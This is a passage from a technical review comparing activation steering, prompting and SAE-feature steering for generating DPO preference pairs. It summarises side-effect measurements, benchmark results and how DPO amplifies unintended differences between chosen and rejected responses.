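| Adding security defences to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

A language model judge gave all of these scores. A second judge, from another model family, agreed closely with it on a subset (rank correlation 0.93). One of the researchers also rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but these ratings met the researchers' threshold for agreement with the judge on only four behaviours.

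### Elaborate or terse

Most of the variation in the matrix follows one pattern. Steering tends to make responses either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, or terser and punchier. Ong and colleagues approximated the matrix by giving each steered behaviour a number $a_i$ for how far it pushes responses toward elaboration, and each measured behaviour a number $b_j$ for how strongly that push affects it. The products $a_i b_j$ account for about 64% of the variance.

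Overlapping definitions alone don't explain the pattern, because the main pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores for unsteered responses to the same kinds of prompt. Length accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern either.

Steering two responses in opposite directions will therefore often make one elaborate and the other terse, whatever the target attribute. For example, if a pair is meant to differ in how clearly the assistant explains its policies, the response steered toward clear explanations would score about a point higher on initiative at the extreme strengths for Gemma-3-4B. It would also explain more background and be less punchy.

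Gentler steering would shrink these unintended differences, but it would also shrink the difference in the target attribute by the same proportion. Using a quarter of the range, for example, would reduce the estimated gap in initiative from 1.09 to about 0.27. These estimates assume a straight-line relationship, which is only an approximation, though the researchers found little curvature. Matching the responses by length wouldn't be enough to isolate the target attribute either, because two answers of equal length can still differ in how many examples and unrequested suggestions they contain.

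Controlling elaboration would also leave many side effects in place. In about half of the significant entries, the main pattern accounts for less than half of the effect. It accounts for little of the effect on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models but more in Qwen2.5-7B, so even someone making preference pairs who knows one model well would have to check again on another.

### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

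Steering toward one behaviour can change another, and the side effects often differ depending on which behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Side effects are commonly predicted from the cosine similarity between steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects, but this measure can't capture such differences because it is the same in both directions.

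This is possible because the vector that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction used to recognise it. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering vectors $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the directions for recognising them are $r_A = (0.6, -0.8)$ and $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. Each vector increases its own behaviour. Steering toward A also changes B by $v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5$, but steering toward B changes A by $v_B \cdot r_A = -0.28$. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors is 0.6 in both cases, so it doesn't show that one effect is negative.

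In the measured matrices, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but which one was best depended on the model. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector also did not predict how much steering with it would change refusals, so low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe to use.

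### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, which they used in three steps:

1. For each behaviour $j$, they fit a linear probe $r_j$, which estimates the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steered one.
2. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer.
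3. They pass the steering vector through the matrix and compare the result with the probe:

$$
\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j
$$

A positive value means that steering toward behaviour $i$ should increase behaviour $j$, and a negative value means that it should decrease it.

The forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. The researchers describe the forecast as substantially better than simple baselines, but an appendix shows that plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, which is too close to the forecast's result to distinguish from chance. The forecast is better at ranking the whole set of side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

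The forecast is much weaker at finding the largest side effects. Its top tenth included only 18% to 23% of them, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of those it included. The size of a side effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours change easily whatever the maker steers. The researchers also picked five likely side effects for each steered behaviour. When they chose the behaviours that other vectors had changed most, 42% to 54% of their picks were large, compared with 25% to 34% when they used the forecast. Choosing by other vectors' effects requires a matrix that someone has already measured.

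### Narrow effects and predictable effects

Chen and colleagues object that the effects of prompts are broad and unpredictable, but these are separate problems. Many expected side effects may be easier to handle than a single unexpected one, because whoever makes the pairs has to find the unexpected one first.

Steering effects can be both narrow and predictable. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward nervousness also made responses more careless, as the correlation between the two traits would suggest, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness. Most side effects in the matrices of Ong and colleagues are broad, but they are highly repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the 100 largest effects had the same sign in at least 99% of cases. Someone who measures a vector's side effects can therefore rely on their general direction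 for similar prompts, but predicting them beforehand is still difficult.

This is some evidence that steering is predictable, but not that it is narrow. It also doesn't show that steering is more predictable than prompting, because the researchers didn't produce the same behaviours with prompts. Prompts have regular side effects too. For example, a model that has to be concise also appears less expert.

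Knowledge about one model may not carry over to another. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models for refusal, bias or hallucination and measured the changes in other safety-related behaviours, which they call entanglement. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and judgments about morality and politics changed most, by an average of more than 10 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points.

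Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left depending on the model. The researchers suggest superposition as a possible cause but did not test it. Their standard procedure rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled.

### Which writing traits can steering control?

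The target attribute matters as much as the side effects. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown made steering vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100.

On both models, the ten traits that steering produced most effectively included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten it produced least effectively included rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect a whole text and resemble the model's usual style. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines,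 but a steering vector pushes every token in the same way. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often did not show the trait.

Steering can also shift a trait more in one direction than in the other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 personality traits and finds that steering mostly strengthens exaggerated or undesirable ones. In one of its two models, steering toward impoliteness raised the impoliteness score by about 41 points on average, while steering toward respectfulness lowered the respectfulness score by 1.6, presumably because the model was already respectful. In a pair meant to differ in politeness, most of the difference might therefore come from making the rejected response rude.

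#### New tasks

A vector that works on one kind of instruction can fail on another. Subbiah and colleagues made their vectors from short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then applied them to summaries and emails based on a source text. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly on both models, while tweet style became much stronger.

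Part of this could come from the scoring, because the researchers used one judge for the short questions and a different judge and scale for the writing tasks. But some traits rose and others fell, so a harsher judge can't explain all of it. Anyone who tunes the steering strength on short questions shouldn't expect the same difference between responses in a dataset that also contains long documents.

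#### Several vectors at once

Combining two vectors weakened both traits. The table shows the average expression of the two traits and the coherence of the text, both out of 100.

| How the vectors were combined | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
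| Averaged at their tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Scaled to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Steering for two traits at once reduced trait expression by 16 to 40 points compared with steering for one at a time. Only the methods that scaled the vectors to equal length kept the text coherent, and one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors on the writing tasks, most methods produced little or no expression of the requested traits.

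The equal-length methods average the vectors and multiply the result by a fixed strength, so each vector contributes half of the total when there are two and a quarter when there are four. This explains some of the decline, and could also explain why coherence rose as vectors were added. A higher overall strength might restore the traits, but the researchers did not tune it for each number of vectors.

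These results are relevant to cancelling a side effect by subtracting a second vector, for example by adding formality and subtracting elaboration. Subbiah and colleagues didn't test cancellation, because they combined only traits that they wanted. But in their experiment, removing the overlap between vectors before adding them didn't prevent interference, and on Qwen it produced the least coherent text of the five methods. Anyone who tries cancellation would have to check that the text still has the target attribute and is still coherent.

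## Which method gives more of the wanted change for less of the unwanted?

Prompts and steering vectors both have side effects, so a fair comparison should measure them at the same change in the target attribute. Comparing methods at a single strength can give the wrong answer. Suppose that at strength 1, method A raises the target attribute by 0.4 with side effects of 0.04, while method B raises it by 0.8 with side effects of 0.10. If A needs strength 2 to reach 0.8 and has side effects of 0.20 there, B is better for a change of 0.8, even though A has smaller side effects at strength 1.

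Strengths also have no common unit across methods. In the SteerScope benchmark described below, they run from 0.2 to 5 for a vector made from average differences and from 5 to 500 for a method called ODESteer. It makes more sense to run each method at many strengths, plot wanted against unwanted change, and compare the curves. One setting dominates another if it produces more of the wanted change and less of the unwanted change. If neither dominates, the choice depends on how large a change the maker of the pairs needs.

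### AxBench and the lead of prompting

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a dozen methods could bring 500 concepts into the answers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The concepts came from labels of SAE features, and many are narrow topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which the researchers placed before the instruction.

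A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contained the concept ($C$), how relevant it was to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$
S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}
$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. For steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for each concept on five instructions, and reported the score on five others. The table averages the two layers tested in each model.

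| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to representations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one steering vector from examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| PCA on differences | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Prompting scored 0.36 higher with the larger model, while none of the steering vectors in the table gained more than 0.01. The simple vectors did badly on both models. PCA on differences is the closest of these methods to the one in ICON², but the two are only roughly similar. AxBench pairs examples at random before subtracting their activations, so many pairs contain two examples of the same kind. ICON² subtracts activations for the same instruction under opposite prompts, and it steers eleven layers instead of one.

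The overall score combines wanted and unwanted change into one number. An otherwise perfect answer that barely mentions the concept gets 1.5, as does a fluent answer that is full of the concept but only loosely relevant. When the researchers plotted the two kinds of change separately, raising the strength lowered relevance for every steering method. In earlier layers, it first increased the presence of the concept and then reduced it, so beyond some point stronger steering reduced both relevance and the presence of the concept.

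### Training the intervention on preferences

The simple vectors are computed from statistics of the activations, without checking what text they produce. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained the vector on text instead, with a method called RePS. For each concept they used 72 preference pairs, each with an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y_c$ that contains the concept. This is the reverse of ICON², which uses steering to make preference pairs.

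The vector has to work in two directions. When it is added, the model should prefer $y_c$. When the model's activations lose their component along the vector, it should prefer $y$. The two margins are

$$
\Delta_+ = \frac{\beta_+}{|y_c|}\log p_+(y_c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_+(y\mid x), \qquad
\Delta_- = \frac{\beta_-}{|y|}\log p_0(y\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_c|}\log p_0(y_c\mid x)
$$

and training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta_+) - \log\sigma(\Delta_-)$. Here $x$ is the instruction, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $p_+$ is the model's probability with the vector added, and $p_0$ is its probability with the component removed. The weight $\beta_+$ is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for $y$ exceeds that for $y_c$, or 1 if that is larger. It therefore puts more weight on responses that the model would rarely write unaided. The weight $\beta_-$ does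 the same for $y$.

To remove the component, RePS replaces the activation $h$ with

$$
h - \frac{\max(h\cdot w,\,0)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w
$$

where $w$ is the vector. For $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the result is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $w$. The negative side of RePS thus teaches absence of the concept, not its opposite. That would suit a pair in which only one response mentions a topic better than a pair in which one response is formal and the other slangy.

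The researchers also drew a random steering strength at each training step so the vector would work over a range of strengths. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* had already trained vectors in both directions, but it measured progress relative to the unsteered model, as DPO does. Wu and colleagues dropped that reference because the unsteered model may give the wanted behaviour a very low probability. On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed both the earlier preference method and ordinary language-model training of the same interventions. Its results were much closer to those of prompting, but still worse.

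Like the DPO loss, the RePS loss has no term for the target attribute. The responses with the concept came from prompting GPT-4o-mini, so the vector may inherit side effects of those prompts.

### SteerScope: comparing whole curves

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues extended AxBench into a suite of 15 measures called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts, and ran the adjustable methods at up to 14 strengths each. GPT-4o-mini scored concept expression from 0 to 2, as in AxBench. Eleven other measures covered side effects:

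- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- how often the model complied with harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones

The researchers subtracted each steered score from the unsteered one, divided the difference by the range of the scale, and averaged the eleven results with equal weight. A composite side effect of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points per measure.

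On both models, any activation steering method that raised concept expression more than prompting did also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, which learns to mimic the effect of a prompt. It acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

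A smaller test with 50 text concepts shows the loss that came with each gain. The figures below are changes from the unsteered 9B model on English instructions, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
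| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes a vector for each concept) | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| One SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| PCA on differences | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The written prompt does better than the last three methods on all these measures. A-PSR gained about 0.33 more concept expression than the written prompt but lost five times as much relevance. On the 2B model, the written prompt also does better than RePS, with a gain of 0.96 against 0.92 and a relevance loss of 0.11 against 0.48.

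These results probably understate somewhat how well the simple vectors work. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the 2B model. In AxBench, the average-difference vector scored 0.297 at layer 10 of that model and 0.178 at layer 20. But even the better score was less than half that of prompting.

The choice of strength, by contrast, favours methods with many strengths to choose from, because the researchers picked one strength per method using the same concepts and English instructions on which they reported results. The judge is also imperfect. In an AxBench check with five people, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.58. People agreed with one another about as well (0.57), so small differences between methods mean little.

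#### Other languages and other training examples

The gap between prompting and simple steering widened when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. On the 2B model, the average-difference vector produced as much of the concept as it did in English, but its relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while the written prompt's rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Someone who tunes a vector on English instructions could therefore see the intended difference in a multilingual dataset and miss a large increase in relevance loss.

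Steering results also depend on which examples are used to build the intervention. The researchers built each intervention five times, using a different set of 24 examples each time. On the 2B model, the average-difference vector improved the overall score by only 0.03, and this gain typically varied by 0.04 between sets. A-PSR improved the score by 0.63, and its gain typically varied by 0.12. The prompts' results didn't vary between sets because prompts use no training examples, though different wording would presumably have changed them.

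### What the composite score leaves out

The composite is an average, so it can hide large losses on individual measures. A score of 0.12 could come from a loss of 12 points on every measure, or from a loss of 66 points on two measures and none on the other nine.

Improvements also offset losses in the average. If steering makes the model refuse an additional 20% of both harmful and harmless requests, its score rises by 20 points on the harmful requests and falls by 20 points on the harmless ones. The average doesn't change, even though a preference pair with one of these added refusals would teach refusal.

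Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depends on equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained undominated in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When they drew weights that concentrate on a few measures, these shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering method that beats prompting, but they would have to know in advance which side effects matter.

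The eleven measures also omit most of the unwanted differences that usually appear in preference pairs. They don't cover length, formality, politeness, list formatting, or the shift between elaborate and terse writing that dominates the cross-effect matrix of Ong and colleagues. A method could have a composite side effect of zero and still make every chosen response twice as long.

SteerScope also compares a steered model with an unsteered one, rather than comparing the two responses in a pair. It therefore counts a loss of fluency even if both responses in a pair would share it, and understates a side effect that moves them in opposite directions.

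The concepts used in these benchmarks also limit the comparison, because adding them may reduce relevance more than changing a typical target attribute would. An answer about taxes almost inevitably becomes less relevant if it has to mention apple trees, but making it more formal need not have that effect.

### Where activation steering has an advantage

SteerScope tests prompting at only one strength. That strength is high, because the instruction for writing the prompts asks for content about the concept even when it seems out of context. The finding that steering doesn't beat prompting therefore applies at or above the level of concept expression that these prompts reach. It provides little evidence about small changes, which ICON² requires because Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the two responses similar.

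Some weak interventions improved scores on other measures. Reversing the direction of steering on the 2B model eliminated gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or turned them into losses. Weak steering in opposite directions could therefore make one response slightly more accurate than the other, even if the target attribute has nothing to do with accuracy.

Steering can also reach high concept expression with less loss of relevance than a crude prompt. On the 9B model, A-PSR and the fixed prompt increased concept expression by almost the same amount, but relevance fell by 0.20 with A-PSR and by 0.51 with the fixed prompt. The fixed prompt kept the text more fluent, so neither method was better on both measures. A better prompt might do as well as A-PSR at that level of concept expression, but the written prompts in this test got no higher than 1.08.

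Learned interventions work better than simple ones. On the 9B model, RePS, HyperSteer and A-PSR each gained more than twice as much concept expression as the average-difference vector, and A-PSR also lost less relevance. ICON²-style data could therefore improve with a better vector. But the learned methods also rely on prompts, so the contrast between changing representations and changing prompts is less sharp. A-PSR trains on the same written prompts as the baseline, and a language model wrote the examples for the other learned methods in response to prompts.

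Someone making preference pairs only needs the better tool, and developers' training of the model to follow instructions is a legitimate reason for prompting to work well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that this training can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. That concern matters for judging what a model's representations contain.

### Do single SAE features give finer control?

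If each SAE feature stands for one concept, steering with a single feature might leave other properties alone. To steer with feature $f$, researchers usually compute

$$
h' = h + \alpha\, m_f\, d_f
$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $m_f$ is its largest activation in a sample of text, which puts strengths for different features on a similar scale. The early results were poor. In both AxBench and the 9B results from SteerScope, a single SAE feature did worse than the average-difference vector, and in SteerScope it lost more relevance than it gained in concept expression.

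#### Choosing better features

The labels were part of the problem, because AxBench used descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing text that activates each feature, and a feature that responds to a concept doesn't always make the model produce it. Detection and steering results differed throughout AxBench. The average-difference vector was among the best at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.929 for prompting, but it was far worse than prompting at steering.

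Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well frequent activation of the feature predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches. They steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing the feature at a value chosen separately for each feature.

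On several forums, the steering scores came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6, which is far above the earlier SAE score of 0.17. Prompting still did better. Filtering by influence on the output helped only a little, so most of the improvement seems to have come from matching features to labels more accurately.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts and the SAE features on forum tags. The tags were simpler, and prompting scores rose with them too. The procedure also starts from features that work and then finds names for them, so someone who already has a target attribute in mind, such as formality, may find no matching feature. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

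#### Does a clearer feature steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three small models to see whether SAEs with more understandable features are also better for steering. They measured interpretability by whether a language model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate that feature, and they measured steering with the AxBench procedure.

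Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. So, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of comparisons.

The researchers then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The new scores are 13% to 41% above those from the best earlier selection rule. The abstract gives an average improvement of 52.52%, which doesn't match these figures. The researchers also tried several subsets of features per SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the improvement may come from that choice.

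Interpretability had no overall correlation with the gain from selection (−0.07, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). This does not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features, because they measured gain as the percentage improvement over each SAE's starting score. An SAE that steers badly at first can more easily improve by a large percentage, and the less interpretable SAEs tended to start lower. Correlating interpretability with the final scores would have been a more direct test.

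Neither study tested whether the selected features change fewer other attributes. Selecting features for a strong effect on the next token could favour broad effects as easily as narrow ones. A readable label such as "polite openings" describes what activates a feature, but not everything that amplifying it will change.

#### Editing only what is already active

A fixed vector pushes every token, including those where the concept has no place. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, avoid this by editing only features that are already active on the current token. Their method works in two stages:

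1. It goes through an existing preference dataset and records which features in an early layer are unusually active in each prompt. It then compares how often each feature in a later layer is active in the chosen and rejected responses. Averaging these differences produces a table that links prompt features to response features.
2. For a new prompt, it takes the 32 most active prompt features, uses the table to find the 16 response features most associated with rejected responses, and weakens them as the model writes.

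If $a_j$ is the activation of a selected feature and $M$ is the largest activation of any feature on that token, the method replaces $a_j$ with $\max(a_j - 0.2M,\, 0)$. When $M = 5$, it subtracts 1, so a feature at 3 falls to 2, a feature at 0.6 falls to 0, and an inactive feature stays at 0.

The table shows MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o grading the answers out of 10. The starting models had already been trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations.

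| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| Prompt prefix | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 |
| Fixed set of SAE features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |

DSPA beat the prompt prefix on all three models here, but on AlpacaEval the prefix won on Gemma-2-9B, by 22.5% to 20.0%. Editing a fixed set of features made every model worse. That version didn't adapt its features to the prompt and didn't use the same token-by-token rule, so it's unclear from this comparison which of the two differences helped DSPA more. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

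DSPA is the most selective form of SAE steering in these studies, but the benchmark measures general quality, not control of one attribute. Of the 50 features that DSPA most often weakens, a language model classed 34 as managing the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only 5 as carrying content. In a random sample of 50 features, the numbers were 15 and 18. Wedgwood and colleagues contrast this with the method in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, which relied mainly on features for how text is laid out. Both methods learned largely style from ordinary preference data, so using either to make pairs about honesty or accuracy would risk adding unwanted differences in style.

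### SAE features and preference pairs

No published work seems to have generated the two responses in a preference pair by steering SAE features. Researchers have used SAEs at almost every other point in the process, including auditing finished datasets. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a term to the training loss that limits feature changes. *The Anatomy of Alignment* uses pairs from UltraFeedback to train an adapter that steers features. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from SAE features and uses it to filter generated responses for repeated rounds of DPO. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates new pairs from a model's internal representations, but it uses a different kind of autoencoder, and the pairs are vectors for training a reward model, not text.

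The nearest case is *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for filling gaps in training data. The method uses an SAE to list the task-relevant features that appear in a large reference collection but not in a smaller dataset. If the reference collection activates 200 task-relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, the dataset's coverage is 0.75 and 50 features are missing. A language model then writes new examples for each missing feature, and the method keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough in the SAE. One of the paper's four tasks is training reward models, for which the language model writes both a chosen and a rejected response. The method therefore uses the SAE to select features and filter examples, but uses prompts to generate the examples.

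An intermediate step of this method comes closer to producing a controlled pair. For each missing feature, Li and colleagues generate several texts from the same prompt and pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. They show these two texts to the language model as examples of what to write and what to avoid. The two texts could also serve as a preference pair whose target attribute is that feature. They would still differ in whatever else random sampling changed, and the SAE score would measure only the difference in the target feature.

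## What does a model learn from the difference between the responses?

DPO teaches a model whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones, including differences that nobody planned. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote an average of 81.1, making almost every word a heading.

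The model can't have been copying the responses, because they all had fewer headings than it normally wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning on the responses with three headings, which does teach copying, lowered the average number of headings to 4.4. Swapping the preference labels lowered it to 1.1. Training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain the overshoot. Pan, Cai and colleagues assume that the chosen and rejected responses come from independent draws, and prove that the DPO loss is then lowest for the model

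$$
\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)
$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of response $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses.

Suppose 40% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones open politely, and nothing else differs. The odds of a polite opening are 0.667 among the chosen responses and 0.111 among the rejected ones, a ratio of 6. With $\beta = 1$, the model that minimizes the loss has 6 times the reference model's odds. If the reference model opened politely 20% of the time, the new model would do so 60% of the time, more often than the chosen responses do. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $6^{10}$, about 60 million, so nearly every response would open politely. Real training stops well short of this minimum, but it moves the model in the same direction. If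 chosen and rejected responses opened politely equally often, the ratio would be 1 and training would not change how often the model opens politely.

The difference between the paired responses therefore determines which way the model changes much more reliably than how much it changes. Someone could use a low steering strength to make the chosen responses only slightly more formal and still get a much more formal model, because $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training also affect how much the model changes.

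### When an unintended cue predicts the label better

Suppose someone wants to teach accuracy. The chosen response is more accurate in 80% of pairs and less accurate in the rest, but it is longer in 95%. If length and accuracy vary independently, the pairs divide like this:

| The chosen response is | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Longer and more accurate | 76% |
| Longer and less accurate | 19% |
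| Shorter and more accurate | 4% |
| Shorter and less accurate | 1% |

Choosing the longer response ranks 95% of pairs correctly, and choosing the more accurate one ranks 80% correctly. For a simple model that uses only these two cues, the loss is lowest when length contributes $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ to the margin and accuracy contributes $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$. When the cues disagree, length adds about 1.56 more to the margin than accuracy does, so the model scores a long, inaccurate answer above a short, accurate one.

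This model learns something about accuracy, which lowers its loss from 0.199 with length alone to 0.160 with both cues. But its reward accuracy stays at 95%, because accuracy never outweighs length.

Balancing the lengths across the dataset would not be enough. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on an unintended cue. The cue may differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, as length does here. Or it may have the same average in both but correlate with the intended attribute, which the paper calls leakage.

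For example, suppose the chosen response is longer and much more accurate in half the pairs, and shorter and slightly more accurate in the other half. Once the model has partly learned to favor accurate responses, the margins might be 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. DPO then weights each pair in the first half by 0.047 and each pair in the second by 0.269. The pairs with shorter chosen responses now dominate training, and the model starts to favor shorter responses.

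Collecting more pairs of the same kind fixes neither problem. Moya and colleagues instead add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted cue, with each response marked as chosen half the time. Their proofs assume that log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, which is only roughly true of real language models. Moya and colleagues also tested the approach on language models.

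Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among chosen ones, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the cues a model is most likely to rely on instead when developers correct for length. It also cites a test in which balancing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Whether a cue is appropriate can depend on the instruction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating of the user on average, but that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

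### Labels based on where a response came from

With opposing prompts or activation steering, a response's origin predicts its label perfectly. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) tested a similar setup by pairing one response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B for each of 60,000 prompts. They labelled the same pairs in two ways. In one version, a reward model picked the chosen response. In the other, they always chose the Gemma response because Gemma is the stronger model. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

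| Labels | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.57 | 14.15 |
| Picked by the reward model | 14.13 | 20.01 |
| Gemma always chosen | 13.26 | 10.31 |

The reward model had already scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs. Relabelling the rest so that Gemma's was always preferred turned a gain of almost 6 points on LLaMA-3.2-1B into a loss of almost 4. The two sources differed consistently in style, such as in their use of emojis, and the trained models learned these differences. Some of the loss probably also comes from worse labels, since the changed labels contradicted the reward model's scores.

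However, labelling by origin can work well. Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen-2.5-3B with responses from the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, on these pairs, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same model on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was made with much stronger models and labelled by GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.0. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the labels based on model size.

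The outcomes probably differed because the two Qwen models write in similar styles, so quality was a relatively consistent difference between them. Gemma and Mistral differ in many habits unrelated to quality. If so, the danger for prompted or steered pairs would depend on how many such habits the prompt or vector changes.

### Style features and alignment features

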